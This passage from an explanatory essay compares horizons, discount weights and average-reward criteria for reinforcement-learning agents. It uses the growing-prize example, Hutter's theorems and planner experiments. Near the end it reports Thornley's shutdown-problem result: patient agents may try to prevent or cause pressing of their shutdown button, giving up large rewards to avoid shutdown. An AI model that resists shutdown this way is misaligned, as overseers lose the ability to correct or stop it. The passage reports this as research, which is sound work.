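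An immortal agent could do much better in this example. It could rest for 1 step and work for 1, rest for 2 and work for 4, rest for 3 and work for 9, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have worked about 98.5% of the time, and this share tends to 100%. The laziness comes from taking the limit of finite plans, and an agent that maximised its long-run average reward would not have to be lazy here.

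Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought any sufficiently large and simple number might work, but that the choice might also prove central to planning in any AI system.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent can be worse than a fixed one. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that faces the growing prize, starting at 1/2, but looks only at the current step and the next. It always plans to collect at the next step, changes its mind when it gets there, and earns nothing. They note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games have such rewards.

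They also prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights on future dates stay in the same proportions to one another as it ages. If the weights depend only on the delay from now, only ordinary discounting, with a constant factor per step, meets this condition. If the weights are tied to fixed dates, many other patterns also meet it, including equal weights up to a fixed final date.

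### When average and discounted value agree

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) studies weights of this second kind. At step k, the agent's discounted value is the weighted average of all its rewards from k onward. Hutter studies the limiting behavior of this value as k increases, whereas 1-optimality keeps the starting date fixed and lets the discount factor rise to 1.

Suppose rewards are bounded, and the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum. Hutter proves that if the long-run average reward and the limit of the discounted value both exist, they are equal. This holds in any environment, including ones where some actions are irreversible.

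Either limit can exist without the other, depending on how fast the agent's effective horizon grows. This horizon is the number of steps that carry half the remaining weight.

| Weight on step k | Effective horizon at step k |
|---|---|
| 0.99ᵏ | 69 steps at every age |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k steps |
| 1/(k (log k)²) | about k² steps |

A stream of alternating runs of ones and zeros, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, has an average reward of 1/2. With a constant discount factor, its discounted value eventually swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs become much longer than the agent's horizon. With the weights in the second row, the value converges to 1/2.

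The running average never converges if each run is twice as long as the last, as in the earlier example where averaging and discounting disagreed. The value under the third row's weights still converges to 1/2, because the agent looks across more and more runs as it ages.

Roughly, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. With weights of 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to age, so each limit exists exactly when the other does. Hutter recommends these weights because they don't require choosing a fixed time scale. Hutter suggests that a person of age k rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

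Like average reward, both limits have the defect that early rewards don't affect them. Hutter's weights avoid this defect only when the agent uses them to choose a plan from a definite starting date.

### What each specification costs

The growing prize, worth n/(n + 1) after n waits, is a useful test for comparing ways to specify a patient agent. With discounting, one more wait multiplies the prize by (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)) and its weight by γ. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when

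γ > 1 − 1/(n + 1)².

At γ = 0.99 the two sides are equal when n = 9, so 9 and 10 waits are equally good. At γ = 0.9999 they are equal when n = 99. The best number of waits is about 1/√(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no stopping time is best for all discount factors near 1.

| Specification | What the agent does with the growing prize | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | collects at step m | ignores everything after m |
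| Constant discount factor γ | waits about 1/√(1 − γ) steps | gives little weight to the far future |
| Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) | waits about √(k/2) steps if the prize appears at step k | is very impatient when young |
| Average overtaking | has no best plan | is reliable only in finite processes |
| Within 0.01 of the optimal value | collects at least 0.99 | needs an arbitrary tolerance and a finite optimal value |
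| Guaranteed end | collects before the end | suits only some tasks |

Giving the agent a long fixed lifetime is simple, and the agent never changes its plans. But the agent may use up everything of value just before its final date, as the finite plans in growth theory consumed all the capital.

An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a further risk from its initial beliefs, which for AIXI depend on a choice of programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for any fixed lifetime, some choice of language makes every policy optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The result no longer applies if the lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

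With a discount factor near 1, most practical models have a best policy, and in a finite process a factor above the Blackwell threshold gives a Blackwell optimal policy. A discount factor near 1 can also replace the average-reward criterion, as in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025). It is hard to know how close to 1 the factor must be.

The agent in the opening section illustrates this difficulty. It looped forever instead of taking a route to its goal with penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and looping is optimal there for every discount factor below about 0.916. If the route instead has 100 steps with penalties rising from 1 to 100, the agent will go to the goal only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.9998.

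*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* proves a general version. If a planning problem has a reachable goal and allows the agent to cycle, then for some positive step costs and discount factor, the optimal discounted plan cycles forever. The paper recommends using real costs, such as time or energy, without discounting, and letting the agent stop at the goal.

Averaging the cost over repeated trips is another option, but it needs a carefully chosen bonus for each arrival. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and costs 10 in total, another takes 5 steps and costs 12, and the agent can circle elsewhere at a cost of 0.2 per step. After each arrival, the agent returns to the start. With a bonus below 8, its best choice is to circle forever. With a bonus above 14, it prefers the 5-step route because it can collect the bonus more often. Only a bonus between 8 and 14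 makes it choose the route with the lowest cost for a single trip.

When weights are attached to dates, the agent's patience depends on its age. Under weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent offered the growing prize at its first step waits one step and collects only 1/2. If the same offer comes at step 1,000, it waits 22 steps and collects about 0.957, and at step 1,000,000 it waits 707 steps and collects about 0.999. A designer who wants patience from the beginning could start the count at a high number, but choosing that number still means choosing a time scale.

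Average overtaking has no such parameter, but it selects a policy as a whole, so a designer still has to make the agent follow that policy. In the button problem, pressing at step 1 ties with pressing at step 1,000,000, so an agent that reconsiders at every step could keep choosing to press later.

The growing prize and the blackmailer's problem have no best plan, but they do have nearly optimal ones, so an agent can handle both by accepting any plan whose value is within a fixed tolerance of the optimal value. The tolerance must apply to the whole plan, because an agent that only checks whether its next action is nearly optimal may still wait for ever.

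For idealised learners, a tolerance also makes the calculation easier. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no program can find AIXI's exactly optimal actions, even if it can revise its answers indefinitely before settling on the right ones. One obstacle is that the program can't always determine whether two actions tie. With a tolerance, either action is acceptable in such cases, and a program of this kind can find near-optimal actions for a suitable definition of value. That result uses discounted rewards, so it doesn't automatically extend to an undiscounted agent.

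Guaranteeing that the process ends, whatever the agent does, avoids most of the difficulties. A fixed deadline works, and so does a constant risk of ending at every step, which amounts to discounting. The growing prize does not meet this condition, because it ends only when the agent collects, and the agent can keep putting that off.

Patience also affects how an agent responds to being switched off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents satisfying some apparently innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it runs and nothing after shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would give up to 99 now to avoid permanent shutdown at the next step. With 0.9999, it would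 give up to 9,999, and without discounting it would give up any finite amount.

### Tests on planners and trained systems

The theorems above concern exact proofs and idealised agents, most of which can compute optimal policies. They don't show that a trained system will wait for ever or circle its goal.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several kinds of discounting on a working program. The program already knew its environment and planned by simulating possible futures, so there was no training. At each step it could take a reward of 4, or work towards a reward of 1,000 that required six consecutive steps of another action. With discount factors of 0.4 or less, it always took the small reward and earned 792 in 200 steps. With factors of 0.6 or more, it earned 33,000. Weights that fell with the date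 made the program more far-sighted as it aged. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights depend on the delay but do not fall by a constant factor, could make it procrastinate. The results matched the theory only after the researchers had tuned the planner's settings.

In the language-model experiments described earlier, discounting shortened answers and sometimes reduced accuracy. The responses were finite, so the experiments didn't test what a trained agent does when it can postpone a reward without limit.
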